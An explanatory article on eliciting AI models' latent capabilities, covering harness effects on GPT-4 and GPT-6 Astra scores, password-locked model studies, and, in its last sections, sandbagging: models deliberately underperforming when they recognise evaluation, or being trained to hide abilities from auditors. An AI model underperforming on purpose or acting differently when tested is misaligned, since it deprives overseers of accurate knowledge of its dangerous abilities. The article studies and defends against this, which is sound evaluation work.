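Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning in their dangerous-capability evaluations. METR (2025) published a template framework based on the Code, with sections on the resources and rigour that evaluations need.

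Developers' reports on particular models vary in detail. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reports on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The reported methods included flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A more recent example comes from the system card, the report OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford looked there for the method behind an internal test of how often the model makes things up. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, they found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. That test doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but if a test that did left out the same details, readers couldn't tell whether evaluators had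 searched for the ability thoroughly or only briefly.

### How large is the gap?

It is hard to compare a better prompt on one test with a new tool on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed many improvements that people can make after a model's original training, including tools, prompts, harnesses and ways of choosing among several answers. They compared these improvements on a single scale, called compute-equivalent gain. In the forum post *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel describe this measure as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training computation to get the same improvement.

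Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 40% and a similar model trained with ten times the computation scores 55%. If a better prompt raises the first model's score to 55%, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. UK AISI says research puts the gains from elicitation as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training computation.

A large multiple may mean only a modest rise in the score, even though it makes the gap sound alarming. In the invented example, a factor of ten corresponds to a rise of 15 points. The multiple also depends on the test, because some skills improve quickly with more training and others hardly at all.

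METR (2024) measured the gap directly by testing several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a small web service. The models worked as agents, meaning the harness let them take one action after another and see the results. The comparison started with GPT-4's base model, for which METR wrote a prompt demonstrating how an agent behaves.

| Version | Tasks completed, % |
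|---|---|
| Base model, simple harness | 5 ± 2 |
| June 2023 release, simple harness | 30 ± 6 |
| June 2023 release, METR's best harness | 38 ± 6 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI's further training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness. METR's own work added only eight points, which could be due to chance, even though its best harness included more tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. The second model was trained on 8,947 human ratings.

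The first gap is partly due to weak prompting, since METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. The second may be underestimated, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API. Still, the pattern fits what happened with GPT-3. Most of the easy gains came from getting a base model to do what the user wanted, and outsiders gained less once a developer had trained the model to do this.

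The same model performed noticeably worse in two popular open-source harnesses of the time, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, than in METR's simple one. An evaluator who uses a more elaborate setup can therefore accidentally lower a model's score.

Some newer figures also show small gaps. A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* reported that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, with a minimal one-tool harness and 74% otherwise. That is only a comment, but the seven-point difference fits METR's result. The largest recent gap comes from a test in which the basic harness lacked something the model normally relies on.

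### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with how many people take. Members of the public can solve all the games. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of this to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

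OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of cutting off its start. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways on 3 September 2026, using games it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses:

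- The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to write in its notes for later turns.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between turns, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long records.

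The table shows Astra's scores, in per cent, at each setting for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to none than in the Standard harness with reasoning set to maximum. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Choosing the best of several runs explains almost none of the difference, because the lowest Provider Adapter score is far above the highest Standard score.

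OpenAI's launch page presents 99.9% as Astra's score. The case for using that score is that OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its customers can turn on the same features. On this view, the Standard harness tests Astra without part of its normal memory.

The Next Web argued that the 99.9% score belonged to an assembled system, not to the model on sale. It also pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on 7.8%.

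ARC Prize now reports both scores, which it treats as measuring different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The other harness shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize did not claim that either score meant Astra was a general intelligence.

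The higher score is good evidence of the model's latent capability. ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter harness doesn't mention giving the model any rules or hints about the games. The harness preserves what the model has worked out, much as written steps let GPT-3 use its earlier results. Its features didn't guarantee success either, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar ones, though on different games. But the lower score is also accurate, because deciding what to write down is part of the task in the Standard harness, and Astra did that less well.

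Other harnesses have produced similar jumps in score. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the harness may give the model different help from the Provider Adapter. If the figure is accurate, Astra is not the only model that can score nearly perfectly on this test, and at least two models score far lower with the Standard harness than with another one.

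A safety evaluator should give more weight to the higher figure, because anyone who wanted to misuse Astra would also turn on the features that help it perform better. Someone using this test to choose between two companies' models needs scores from the same harness.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

With GPT-4 and Astra, evaluators can't say how much of the model's ability they found, because a better method might exist. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves and then testing whether elicitation recovers it.

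In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like one with 1 billion unless it saw the password. Its score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover. The researchers then tried to recover that ability by training the locked models further without using the password.

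Some evaluators distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. They say a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt testing whether a model can translate French words could reasonably ask it to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French dictionary.

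| Further training | Result |
|---|---|
| Good examples of code or mathematics | One was often enough to recover most of the ability |
| Good examples of multiple-choice answers | A few hundred recovered most of it |
| Good examples of explaining a bug | Fast improvement, but short of the full ability |
| Examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B | Better than Llama 7B, but often far short of the full ability, however many examples |
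| The model's own attempts, marked right or wrong | Most of the ability for code and bugs, if the first attempts were good enough |

Multiple-choice questions may have needed more examples because each answer is only a letter, which a model can memorise without learning how to solve the problem. A page of working contains more information because it shows the steps of a competent answer.

Training a model on one locked subject often unlocked others. Training on one branch of mathematics restored its ability in the rest, and some of this transfer still occurred when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others, so evaluators can't assume that whatever examples are convenient will bring out a hidden ability.

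The result with weaker examples is relevant to real evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude model. If Claude 3 had abilities that the earlier model lacked, those examples might not have brought out all of them.

A form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own marked attempts, worked only if the model sometimes succeeded. In one version, researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. If the model gets 10% of its attempts right, all 64 will typically be correct. At 1%, only about six will be. At one in 10,000, there is a 94% chance that none will be, and the model then trains on wrong answers picked at random. This is why the method struggled with mathematics, where the locked model was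 imitating a weak model that was very bad at it.

These locks may have been easier to undo than failures that arise naturally. The researchers added them by fine-tuning finished models, and fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Locking also trained the models to do the task well when the password was present, so the hidden ability may have been easier to bring out than one a model had never practised.

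Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, also compared elicitation techniques on models that hide abilities until given a password, and introduced a new way of training such models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that earlier password-locked models were easy to unlock with prompts or further training. When almost any method unlocks a model, one method's success is weak evidence that it would work on a harder case. The lock must also leave the ability intact, because otherwise evaluators would be looking for something the model no longer has.

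### Models that underperform on purpose

GPT-3 failed when it continued a request as if it were the start of a worksheet or a forum post. Its mistakes did not depend on whether someone was testing it, and a clearer prompt made the right answer more likely. The searches described so far mostly rely on models behaving this way, and assume that a model will show an ability it has once evaluators remove whatever was preventing it.

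That assumption fails when a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The model may understand the task and still give a poor answer, so rewording the request may not help. Greenblatt and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A developer could train a model to hide abilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from regulators. Or a model with goals of its own could recognise that it is being evaluated and behave as if it were harmless.

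Deliberate underperformance also weakens some of the evidence discussed earlier. When a model fails repeatedly on varied prompts, this normally suggests that few prompts of that kind work. But if the failures share a cause that rewording doesn't affect, they are not independent tries.

Fine-tuning is a more promising way to find latent capability than prompting because it changes the model itself and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. METR suggests that evaluators also test their whole procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If they can't find the ability without the password, they have less reason to trust a low score on the model they are evaluating.

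But fine-tuning needs either good examples to imitate or occasional successes to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real models might explore too little for reinforcement learning to work as well as it did on the models they studied. Evaluators can write examples themselves for tasks that people can do, but they may have no good examples to give a model whose hidden ability exceeds their own.
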